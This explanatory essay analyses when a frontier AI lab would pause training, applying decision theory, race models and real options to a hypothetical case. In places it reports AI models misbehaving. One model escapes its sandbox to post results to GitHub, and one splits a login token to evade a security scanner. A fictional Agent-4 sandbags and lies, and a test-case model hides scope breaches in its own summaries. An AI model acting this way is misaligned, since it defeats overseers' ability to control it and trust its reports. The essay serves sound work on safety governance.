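# How a frontier AI lab would decide whether to pause: models of organizational decision-making

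## What a pause is, and the test case

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each temporarily stopped part of their own work, citing safety. A pause here means a deliberate, temporary stop to the training, testing, internal use or release of a model. AI models often run late, and a delay alone is not a pause. For example, in November 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said only that Opus 3.5, a model the company had planned for that year, would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. He gave no sign that anyone had decided to stop work on it, so it doesn't count as a pause.

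Arguments about AI risk often assume that a lab would see evidence that a model is dangerous, weigh the danger against what it would lose by stopping, and choose whether to pause. This treats a company of thousands of people as one person with one set of goals, which may be a perfectly good simplification. But researchers who study organizations have rival accounts of how such decisions are made. In some, the decision results from routines that nobody designed for the purpose. In others, departments bargain over it, the chief executive makes it alone, or it depends on which problems and ready-made solutions happen to be under discussion at the time. These accounts lead to different expectations about when a lab would stop, and after what kind of evidence.

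### Where a lab can stop

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of work on a new model, in which the lab trains the model on a large amount of data. In the 2024 interview, Amodei said this can take months and needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. Stopping halfway leaves those chips idle until someone finds other work for them, so pausing pretraining costs least before it starts. Anthropic did this late in 2026, when it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

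In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the lab gives the model tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Each attempt is a run, and a lab does enormous numbers of them. By this stage the model writes and executes code and uses tools, so it can break things. A pause here can be partial. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI held back a major training effort in August 2026, but some training and testing of its Astra models met the company's new security standards while many other workloads waited for upgrades.

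The lab's own staff start to use the model before any customer sees it. They give it real work on the company's systems, including research on the next model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause of this stage alone, in which employees lost access to a model built for very long tasks and later got limited access back. Release to customers comes last. Anthropic's pause of late 2026 covered this stage too, with the company holding back the general release of new advanced models.

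Postponing a release is only part of a pause, though outsiders can easily mistake it for the whole because they mostly see releases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which sets out the company's August measures, points out that the risks of developing and testing models inside the lab also grow as the models become more capable. A lab that postpones a launch but keeps training the model and using it for its own research has not reduced those risks.

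### Why the evidence is usually ambiguous

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Examples range from a model that deletes the wrong files because it misread its permissions to one that hides what it is doing. Reinforcement learning is one common cause. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward something they can measure, and where that differs from what they intended, the model learns to do what is rewarded. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on checking models throughout their development, warns that badly specified rewards can even teach a model to gather resources or influence as a step towards some other goal.

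A lab sees how a model behaves, and that evidence is ambiguous when it fits both a harmless explanation and a dangerous one. OpenAI's account of its long-running model gives an example. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. But under the instructions for the benchmark it was working on, participants were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and posted the results on GitHub. It may have had two conflicting orders and worked hard to follow the wrong one, or it may have learned to treat any barrier as something to get round, or both.

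Forgetting is another possible innocent explanation. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work, and that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. So a model that breaks a rule late in a long task may have forgotten it. Another episode is harder to explain innocently. The model was trying to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, and it wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. It is still unclear how far this behaviour extends. The model may have been overeager on one task, or it may do this sort of thing whenever a rule prevents it from getting a result.

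Testing is also difficult because models can often tell when they are being tested. *Embedded Assessments* cites a 2026 finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that the frequency of remarks about being evaluated by o3, an OpenAI model, rose from 2% to over 20% during one stretch of reinforcement learning. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test, and so is bad behaviour, since a model that thinks it is in an exercise may treat the rules as part of the exercise. The monitors that watch for trouble also make mistakes, and OpenAI built its new one so that a user can let the model continue after a false alarm.

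### The vote in *AI 2027*

A well-known version of the decision comes from fiction. *AI 2027* is a forecast in story form that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. Its fictional lab, OpenBrain, leads the field, and by September 2027 it depends on a system called Agent-4 for most of its AI research. Agent-4 runs only inside the company. (OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outsiders, so the institute learned nothing.)

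The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Copies of it do better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added, which is odd unless the copies without noise were trying to do those tasks badly. Probes, which measure a model's internal activity roughly as an EEG measures a brain's, keep flagging thoughts of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety researchers have also deliberately misaligned some models, and those experiments suggest that the lab's methods would fail to detect or remove misalignment if Agent-4 had it. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and each oddity on its own would look like the ordinary messiness of AI work.

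The researchers write a memo, and somebody leaks it to the *New York Times*. After the outcry, the company and the government form a joint Oversight Committee, and the researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed, with more safety training and better monitoring.

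The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The committee and the evidence are the same in both, so the difference is two members changing sides. *AI 2027* attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but the outcry and the researchers' briefing both came before the split. After that vote, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. It shuts the model down only after researchers question isolated older copies about their research and catch them in contradictory lies.

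The committee's argument depends heavily on the lab's lead, which is an assumption. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), places two strong competitors just one month behind OpenBrain, because the real race looked closer by the start of 2026.

A second example is an invented newspaper report, circulated online in April 2026, in which Anthropic stops training new models but keeps its existing products running. Nearly all of the report covers the aftermath: falling share prices, new sponsors for a bill in Congress, and employees mourning their equity. It says little about the decision itself, except that the board and the company's independent trust approved it and that the official explanation was a single sentence about inadequate safety techniques. Some readers found this the least believable part, because they expected a company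 like Anthropic to stop only over something specific and frightening, and to then show others what it was.

Neither story explains much about how the people in charge got to their answer. One supplies a vote count and the other an announcement.

### Allison's question

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, found a similar gap in writing about foreign policy. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), a conference paper that became a famous article the next year, he explained the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 in three ways. He had noticed that most analysts explain a government's action by looking for a goal that would make it a sensible choice, as though "the Soviet Union" or "the United States" were a single person. He called this Model I, or the rational policy model, now more commonly known as the rational-actor model. ("Model" here means a way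 of explaining events, not an AI model.) Under Model II, the organizational-process model, the analyst asks which organizations produced which parts of the event and what existing procedures they were following. Under Model III, the bureaucratic-politics model, the analyst asks who bargained with whom, and with what power, to arrive at the result.

Allison used chess to show the difference. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is making them according to a plan. After several games, though, the moves might look like the work of a loose alliance of departments, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or of several players with separate aims who bargain over every move. In Allison's example, black moves a rook and loses a knight. Black gains nothing comparable, but the rook becomes the main guardian of its corner of the board. The move looks like a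 blunder if one player controls all the pieces, but much less like one if several players bargained over it and one of them cares mainly about the rook.

He picked the blockade because it should have suited Model I. A small group made the decision in a crisis, with the country's survival at stake, so if routines and bargaining shaped the result even there, they probably matter in more ordinary cases too. A lab's decision about whether to pause is similar, with a few senior people, little time and possibly very high stakes.

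Allison also distinguished between describing, explaining, predicting, evaluating and recommending, which people tend to confuse, and he kept mainly to explaining. The distinction matters for labs because arguments about what a company will do quickly turn into arguments about what it should do. If a lab keeps training despite a warning because its schedule has no time set aside for stopping, the schedule may explain the decision, but it doesn't justify it. The AI Futures Project made the same distinction. It based the ending in which the lab races on what seemed most plausible to its writers. It wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that branching point, and warned readers not to take it as a recommendation.

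### The test case

Allison could compare his three explanations because he applied them all to the same event. The test case allows the same kind of comparison for a lab. It is hypothetical, and no lab has reported these facts, though most of them resemble something real.

- A lab is three months ahead of its rivals. It is midway through reinforcement learning on a new model, with a launch due in eight weeks.
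- Monitors flag 40 of 200,000 runs in which the model acted outside its permitted scope and left this out of the summary it wrote afterwards.
- The cause may be a faulty training environment, an artefact of testing, or a concealed aim.
- The lab can go on, go on with limits, or stop for six weeks.

Forty in 200,000 is one run in 5,000. By comparison, IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity. That is fewer than one in 10,000, so the rate in the test case is at least twice as high. Many of OpenAI's alerts came from employees deliberately provoking the system, and no real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. The comparison is loose because a model in the middle of reinforcement learning isn't doing the same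 work as a coding assistant in daily use, and the two sets of monitors may not count the same things.

The rate also doesn't show the cause. If the training environment is faulty, the scoring may reward finished tasks without penalizing the use of a forbidden tool, or it may favour short, clean summaries, so that a model loses points for admitting it used one. The flagged runs should then cluster in a few environments, which engineers can repair. But a model that was rewarded for leaving out its breaches was learning to leave them out, and repairing the environment doesn't remove that habit.

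The breaches would be less worrying if they were an artefact of testing. The monitors might be using an outdated list of permissions, in which case the model did nothing wrong, or the model might have thought an artificial task was a game. If the model has a concealed aim, however, it doesn't mention the breach because disclosure would lead to correction. The forty runs could then be only the ones in which it hid the breach poorly, and nobody would know how many others the monitors missed.

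Continuing the training with limits could mean dropping the suspect environments, cutting the model's access to tools and adding monitors, much like the chief executive's compromise in *AI 2027*. The six-week stop pauses reinforcement learning but doesn't affect the lab's existing products. It is about as long as the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026. If no other launch work can go ahead during the stop, the launch moves from eight weeks away to fourteen. If rivals keep up their pace, the lab's lead shrinks from about thirteen weeks to about seven. Six weeks may not be long enough to find the cause.

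## The lab as a single rational actor

In Allison's Model I, a single actor has a set of goals, considers several possible actions, makes one estimate of the consequences of each, and picks the action whose consequences best serve its goals. An analyst applying this model to a lab works out what they would do in the lab's place.

One defence of the model is that it needs little information. An outsider who knows roughly what a lab stands to gain and lose can predict its choice without knowing who said what in which meeting, which outsiders seldom know. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, add that ignoring each decision-maker's inner workings lets an analyst concentrate on how decision-makers affect one another. They also thought Allison's version, Model I, was too weak. It has no uncertainty, covers a single moment and barely allows for the other side's reactions,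 so its poor showing on the missile crisis is weak evidence of what a better version could explain. A fair test of the model on labs has to include both uncertainty and rivals.

The other defence comes from economics, where the same model describes firms. Firms that choose badly lose money, and they either close or copy the firms that chose better. The survivors then behave as if they had calculated the best choice, even if nobody did. This argument works best for choices that firms make often and whose results they see quickly, such as prices. Labs have decided only a few times whether to pause, and if a catastrophe ended the market, competition could do little to correct the decisions that led to it. Competition also rewards what is good for the firm. If it makes labs rational, they will weigh harm to outsiders only as far as it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers for the lab.

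### The pause threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the model is seriously misaligned, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the share of that loss a pause would avert, and *C* the cost of pausing. The expected benefit of a pause is *p* × *r* × *L*, so a rational lab pauses if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

In the test case, *C* covers idle chips, late revenue and ground lost to rivals. Suppose *C* is 3, *r* is 0.5 and *L* is 100, so the threshold is 3/50, or 6%. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

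Next the lab needs a value for *p*. Suppose it put the chance of serious misalignment at 2% before the monitors flagged anything. Of 1,000 models like this one, 20 would then be misaligned. Suppose also that a pattern like the forty flagged runs would appear in half of the misaligned models and a tenth of the others. Then 10 misaligned models and 98 harmless ones would show the pattern, so a model that shows it has a 10 in 108 chance of being misaligned, or about 9.3%. (The two rates affect this result only through their ratio, which is five to one.) An innocent explanation is still much more likely, but 9.3% is above 6%, so the lab pauses.

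One faulty environment could have produced all forty runs, though, so they are not forty separate pieces of evidence. If the lab multiplied the odds of misalignment by five for each run, it would be 93% sure of misalignment after the fourth, which is absurd.

The decision is also sensitive to numbers that nobody can check. With a starting estimate of 1% instead of 2%, the same evidence raises the lab's estimate to only 4.8%, so it does not pause. Two people could agree about everything in the logs and still disagree about whether to pause because their starting estimates differ.

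The value of *r* matters just as much. At 9.3%, the pause is worth its cost only if it averts about a third of the loss or more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an illustrative figure for general progress in safety research, in which a year of it cuts the danger from later models to about 36% of what it would have been. At that rate six weeks would cut the danger by only about 11%, and if that were the pause's whole effect, the threshold would rise to about 27%. So an *r* of 0.5 makes sense only if the lab expects to find and fix this particular fault. (A pause also buys information, which has a value of its own that the rule leaves out.)

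The threshold also depends on whose losses *L* includes. If the lab counts only its own losses, which come to 40, its threshold is 3/20, or 15%, so the same evidence still leads it to 9.3% and it continues training. Starting from 2%, it would need evidence almost nine times as likely under misalignment as under alignment before it stopped, compared with about three times for a lab that counts everyone's losses.

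### What rivals do to the sum

A pause gives rivals time to catch up, which raises *C*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small model to show how much the size of the lead matters. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* (for "enmity") measures how much it minds losing.

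Suppose all the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up has to drop to *s* − Δ to overtake it, and its expected payoff from winning is also *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to cut corners and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With half the enmity, the chance falls to 40%.

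In effect, the leader gives up lead time for safety, and so does the lab in the test case, where a six-week stop uses up almost half of a thirteen-week lead. If the lead were only a month, as in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, the same stop would put the lab behind, and *C* would probably jump. But according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the same group estimates in its proposal for pacing AI that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader. By that estimate, a six-week stop would give up little of the lead.

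Rivals also affect how much harm a pause would avert, because they may cause the disaster themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this to its limit, where a catastrophe would hit every competitor whoever caused it. The loss then appears on both sides of each competitor's comparison and cancels out, so the advantage of going first decides the matter. This argument is good when the rival is about to run the same risk. It is weaker in the test case, where the danger may come from a habit that one model picked up in training. A rival's model might not have that habit, so pausing would still avert some of the risk, though labs that train their models in similar ways may well produce similar faults.

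In Gan's model of the race, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the added danger, much like the lab with *L* = 40. The labs get through the most dangerous period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in 18 months. Under a common rule, it would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4% instead of 75%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the more informative result is the difference between the two cases. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less of that difference, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

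Even so, selfish firms can have reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any moment. The danger grows as the leading firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high enough, permanent racing isn't stable, because a leader whose AI is level with safety research gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once, so a rational firm races even though the difference is only 1.5%. Fudenberg and Koh note that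 restraint would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else. In the test case, counting that harm lowers the threshold from 15% to 6%.

The two race models disagree about secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about one another can make the teams more reckless. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and skill spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's skill and 67% if everybody knows everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to each other. Real labs do respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide on this point.

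Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, come closest to modelling the pause threshold, although their preprint is about states. Each of two states either pauses or races, and a loss of control can cost it more than a safe win is worth, whereas in Armstrong's model a disaster costs a team no more than that. Each state has one threshold for pausing if the other pauses and another for pausing if the other races. When the cost of losing control is above the first and below the second, both states would pause, but only if they trusted each other to. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the leader is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe more than being overtaken, while the laggard sees a chance to win. A lab with a comfortable lead could be in the same position as the leading state.

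### Can any choice prove the model wrong?

Nobody outside the lab can observe *L*. An analyst can explain a pause by saying that the lab counted everyone's losses, or a decision to continue by saying that it counted only its own. In both cases the analyst infers the goal from the act, as Allison said users of Model I usually do. Official explanations don't help much. Anthropic presented its delay in late 2026 as a way to improve safety, which is consistent with a wide range of values for *L*.

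Race models have a version of this problem. Gan sets the pull of the commercial prize at whatever strength makes racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then finds that the prize explains most of the incentive to race. Nor does a race reveal what the racers want. Bendor and Hammond make this point with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A lab that keeps training might much prefer that everyone stopped. (Whether AI is such a dilemma is disputed. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in the racer's interest at all.)

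The best reply is that an analyst doesn't need to know a lab's values if those values stay the same. Allison drew two propositions from Model I: an option becomes less likely as its disadvantages grow and more likely as they shrink. The table changes one fact about the test case at a time. The percentages in brackets are the thresholds.

| What changes | Chance of misalignment | Lab that counts all losses | Lab that counts its own |
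|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.3% | Pauses (6%) | Goes on (15%) |
| The flagged runs come from many unrelated environments, which is twice as likely under misalignment | 16.9% | Pauses (6%) | Pauses (15%) |
| The flagged runs come from a few environments, which is a third as likely under misalignment | 3.3% | Goes on (6%) | Goes on (15%) |
| A smaller lead doubles *C* to 6 | 9.3% | Goes on (12%) | Goes on (30%) |
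| A larger lead halves *C* to 1.5 | 9.3% | Pauses (3%) | Pauses (7.5%) |

Whatever a lab's values, each change either moves the lab in the direction the model predicts or doesn't affect its choice. If a lab became more willing to pause as the evidence weakened, with nothing else changing, that would count against Model I. In practice, other things usually change at the same time. A worrying test result might arrive in the same month as a rival's launch, and an analyst can then again choose weights that make the model fit the lab's decision.

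The details of a decision can rule out some explanations for it. Allison describes how two RAND analysts, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, rejected the idea that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba to probe American intentions. The Soviets were also installing a more expensive and more visible type of missile, which didn't fit that goal. Similarly, if a lab postpones a release but keeps using the model for its own research, fear of losing control of the model inside the company is a poor explanation for the delay. Even Gan's model can't fit every case, because if the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months, no prize is strong enough to make labs choose the research share he assumes.

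Model I is weaker at predicting timing. Allison applied it to surrender in war, where it implies that a nation quits once the costs of fighting outweigh the benefits. In the five cases he had examined, every nation surrendered later than that. The model was right that nations rarely surrender while they are winning, but wrong about when they surrender. Five cases are a small sample, and a six-week pause is far easier to reverse than a surrender. Still, it wouldn't be surprising if labs also paused some time after the costs of continuing began to outweigh the benefits.

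### The prediction for the test case

The threshold compares a full stop with continuing as before, but the lab can also continue with limits. For a lab that counts all losses, stopping has an expected benefit of 4.6 and a cost of 3, a net gain of 1.6. Limits that cost 1 would do better only if they averted more than about 28% of the loss. They may well do so if the cause is a faulty environment. But a concealed aim probably accounts for most of *L*, and extra monitors are less likely to work against it because the model already hides things from them.

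So Model I predicts that this lab stops reinforcement learning for six weeks as soon as its estimate passes 6%, no matter who reported the forty runs. The coming launch matters only through its effect on *C*. If engineers trace the runs to a faulty environment and the estimate falls well below 6%, training resumes early. A lab that counts only its own losses keeps training, and adds limits at that price only if they avert more than about 27% of what it stands to lose.

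## Pausing as a real option

A lab that holds off can decide again later, when it may know more, while some of the alternatives can't be undone. The pause threshold leaves this out because it treats the decision as a single choice, based on what the lab knows that day. Holding off preserves what economists call a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take or abandon a business step later. The name comes from financial options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price.

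*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government that is planning a canal through Everglades National Park. McDonald and Siegel think the government should build only if the benefits exceed the building costs and the lost recreation by some margin, rather than whenever there is any net benefit. Building would damage the ecology permanently, whereas a government that waits can still build next year.

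The launch in the test case has the same structure. Suppose launch day comes and nobody has found the cause of the forty flagged runs, so the chance of serious misalignment is still 9.3%. Launching a sound model is worth 20, launching a misaligned one is worth −100, and a six-week delay is worth −3. (These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.) Launching at once has an expected value of about 8.9, which is above zero, so launching looks worthwhile by a simple expected-value calculation. But if the lab waits six weeks and the investigation is certain to find the cause, it can launch a sound model and cancel a misaligned one, which raises the expected value to about 15.1.

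All of that gain comes from being able to cancel the launch. If the six weeks revealed nothing and the lab launched anyway, it would have lost 3. Waiting is worthwhile only if the investigation would catch at least about a third of misaligned models. For a lab that counts only its own loss of 40, the investigation would need to catch about 81% of them.

### When to go ahead and when to give up

A lab can postpone more than once, so the full problem is harder than choosing between now and six weeks from now. McDonald and Siegel solved this problem for a firm that can wait indefinitely. The published version of their paper (1986) applies the same analysis to closing a project, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) covers the wider theory.

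In the basic model, a project's value moves up and down at random. Its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its yearly changes. The interest rate is *r*, and the payout rate, δ, is the income a firm misses each year by not yet having the project, as a share of the project's value. Two numbers solve the equation

½σ²β(β − 1) + (*r* − δ)β − *r* = 0,

one above 1 (β₁) and one below 0 (β₂). They give the two triggers:

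- The firm invests when the project's value rises to β₁ / (β₁ − 1) times its cost.
- The firm abandons the project when its value falls to β₂ / (β₂ − 1) times its salvage value, which is what the firm would get for closing it.

With *r* and δ both at 4% and volatility at 20%, about that of the stock market, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β is 2 or −1. The firm invests when the project is worth twice its cost and abandons it when its value falls to half its salvage value. If volatility doubles to 40%, the firm waits to invest until the project is worth about 3.7 times its cost, and abandons it only when its value falls to about 0.27 times its salvage value.

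Volatility matters this much because a firm that waits can invest if the project's value soars and decline if it collapses, so a large collapse hurts it no more than a small one. But waiting also delays the benefit, and *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes the choice as one between a larger net benefit and an earlier one.

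The same reasoning explains why the firm is slow to abandon a project. Closing it for good means missing any recovery, and a recovery is more likely when the project is more uncertain. Uncertainty is therefore a reason both to delay an irreversible step and to keep a doubtful project going.

People who argue about AI labs can therefore use the same theory to give opposite advice. Someone who thinks release is the irreversible act will say the lab knows too little to release the model, while someone who thinks the lab would never recover from stopping will say it knows too little to stop. They disagree about which act the lab could undo, so more talk about uncertainty won't settle the argument.

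A temporary pause differs from abandonment, though, because a lab that stops reinforcement learning for six weeks still has the model, the staff and the chips, and can start again. It loses six weeks, which matters mainly if a rival uses them to overtake it. So the case for keeping doubtful projects alive is a fairly poor argument against pausing training, although it is a good one against deleting the model.

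### Rivals and catastrophes

McDonald and Siegel also consider an innovator with no patent who waits to launch a product and finds that another firm has brought out a better or cheaper version. They model this as a constant chance that the project's value suddenly drops to zero. The formula for how long to wait adds that chance to the interest rate, so the firm becomes less patient.

With the 20% volatility used above and no expected growth in the project's value, a firm that expects such a rival in a year, on average, invests once the project is worth about 1.15 times its cost, instead of twice its cost. If it expects the rival in three months, about the lead in the test case, the threshold falls to 1.07 times cost. Fear of being overtaken therefore leaves the firm close to the simple rule of going ahead whenever benefits exceed costs.

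This probably overstates the pressure on a lab. A lab that comes second can still sell its AI model, so being overtaken doesn't reduce that model's value to zero. The rival's arrival is also random in this model, while real rivals respond to what the leader does. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) notes that economists have combined option theory with game theory to allow for such responses. The results depend heavily on numbers that nobody can estimate well for many important projects.

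The formulas fit catastrophe less well than they fit competition. In the basic model, a project's value changes in small proportional steps and never falls below zero, so a firm that invests can lose at most what it put in. A misaligned AI model could suddenly do harm far greater than the project's value.

Treating a catastrophe as one of McDonald and Siegel's sudden drops to zero would make matters worse by reversing the answer. In their model the drop threatens the firm while it waits, which is a reason to hurry, whereas a catastrophe that the lab would cause by going ahead is a reason to wait. McDonald and Siegel also point out that more volatility can lower the value of the option to wait if the project's value is close to a floor from which it can't recover. So the figures of 2 and 3.7 shouldn't be applied to a lab. The canal argument still holds because it doesn't depend on those figures.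 A lab should want a larger margin before a step it can't take back, provided it expects to learn something by waiting.

### Projects that never quite fail

The formulas assume that news arrives without any effort by the firm. A lab learns the cause of forty odd runs only if its own staff investigate, and the same staff can change the model while they do so. Adner and Levinthal think this difference undermines much of the talk of real options in business. A financial option has a published price and often a known expiry date, and its holder can't improve the underlying share, whereas a research project has no such price or date and the firm works on it all the time.

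Firms find it hard to stop when they should. If engineers try a technology and miss their target, they learn only that it didn't work in that time, with that money and for that use. It might still succeed with more time or in a different market. No result can show that a project will never succeed, a problem Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure".

An executive with many projects can close one without much pain, but the managers who run it may have staked their careers on it. At one technology company that Adner and Levinthal talked to, people used the name "death row" for projects that the company had formally agreed to end but that kept surviving. A firm that wrongly assumes it will stop on time will value projects too highly, and may start some that it should have refused.

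If a model is flagged, the lab could drop the suspect environments, add another round of safety training, sell the model to fewer customers or keep it for internal research. Because any of these might work, there may never be a point at which the model has clearly failed.

Adner and Levinthal propose fixing deadlines, milestones and a narrow purpose at the start, and they accept that a firm that does so will throw away some useful discoveries. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, a reply in the same journal issue, object that this ignores learning, because the people who write a stopping rule know less than the people who later apply it. They also argue that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility, since a firm can shrink a project or redesign it. In one of their examples, a team planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth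 services, then switched to small paid trials. The company later folded the venture into an existing business, which was easier because it had spent less.

McGrath and colleagues list other things that help firms end projects, including a change of senior management, regular evaluation, and having someone other than the person who started a project judge it. They agree with Adner and Levinthal that a firm isn't a single actor. Another reply, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that the tendency to keep funding failing projects occurs mostly outside unregulated, profit-seeking business. If that is right, a commercial lab under light regulation should be fairly good at dropping bad projects.

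Adner and Levinthal's rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), argues that the replies treat a real trade-off as a problem of implementation. This seems right, at least about labs. A rule written before training may well specify the wrong warning sign, as McGrath and colleagues would expect. But if the people who want the launch can rewrite the rule after seeing the forty runs, they can probably find a version the model passes.

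Persistence isn't always a mistake, however. McGrath and colleagues mention research in which firms kept underperforming investments longer than a simple value calculation would recommend, as option theory predicts. Adner later wrote about "rational escalation in the presence of sunk costs" (2007). For example, finishing a project can make sense even if starting it did not, because less money remains to be spent. Eight weeks before a launch, most of a model's cost has already been spent and most of its revenue is still to come. An outsider who sees a lab continue at that point can't easily tell good judgement from an inability to stop.

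### Evidence from cancer drugs

Drug trials offer a way to separate the two, because different kinds of firms face the same decision and the results are measurable. A new drug goes through small Phase I trials, mainly for safety, then larger Phase II trials, which also test whether it works, and then very large Phase III trials. After each phase, the firm decides whether to pay for the next one.

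*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Mature firms, which usually had many drugs in development, sponsored 139 of them. The other 96 came from early-stage firms, which had no drug on the market and often only one or two in trials.

| Sponsor | Phase I drugs that entered Phase II within two years | Of those, drugs that entered Phase III within three years |
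|---|---|---|
| Mature firms | 45.3% | 34.9% |
| All early-stage firms | 61.4% | 13.6% |
| Early-stage firms with little cash | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| Early-stage firms with plenty of cash | 75.6% | 3.2% |

The early-stage firms went ahead more often and with worse drugs. In their Phase II trials, tumours shrank in about 6% of patients, compared with 12% in the mature firms' trials. A rational firm would continue if the expected payoff, minus the cost of the next trial, is at least what it would get for dropping the drug. Guedj and Scharfstein explain the difference by adding a private benefit from continuing for managers of one-drug firms, who could lose their jobs or find their expertise worthless if the drug were dropped. A manager with a dozen drugs has less reason to favour any one of them. Over-optimism would have the same effect as the private benefit.

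The data don't support the alternative explanation that the small firms were pursuing riskier drugs with larger potential payoffs, which would be a sensible use of an option. Their drugs were no more novel on average, and those that reached the market earned about $13 million in their first year, compared with about $100 million for the mature firms' drugs. The sales comparison is weak, however, because only seven drugs from early-stage firms reached the market.

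Large firms may also simply be better at running trials. Danzon (2005) and her co-authors found that drugs developed in an alliance tended to do better in Phases II and III, particularly if the partner was a large firm. That could explain some of the gap. It doesn't explain why small firms with plenty of cash did so much worse than small firms without it, unless the richer ones were also less skilled. A shortage of money seems to have forced some firms to make the decision that their managers would have avoided. (The 3.2% is one drug out of 31, so the exact figure means little.)

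Like a cash-rich firm with only one drug, a well-funded lab that depends on its next model is unlikely to stop because funders refuse it money, and its managers have no other project to switch to. The comparison fits cancelling a model much better than pausing one, because a small firm may not survive dropping its only drug, while a lab can return to a model it has paused.

### Back to the forty runs

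The rational-actor model predicted that a lab that counts all losses would stop reinforcement learning at once. A lab that thinks in terms of options would first ask what it couldn't undo. Labs save copies of a model during training, so if the model picks up a bad habit in the next few weeks, the lab can go back to an earlier copy and lose only the computing time. Researchers can study a saved copy while training continues. The launch is eight weeks away, so a six-week investigation could finish without delaying it.

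If most of the danger comes after launch, this lab continues training with limits, investigates, and decides about the launch when the date is close. If it still doesn't know the cause by then, and more work seems likely to find it, it postpones the release while training continues.

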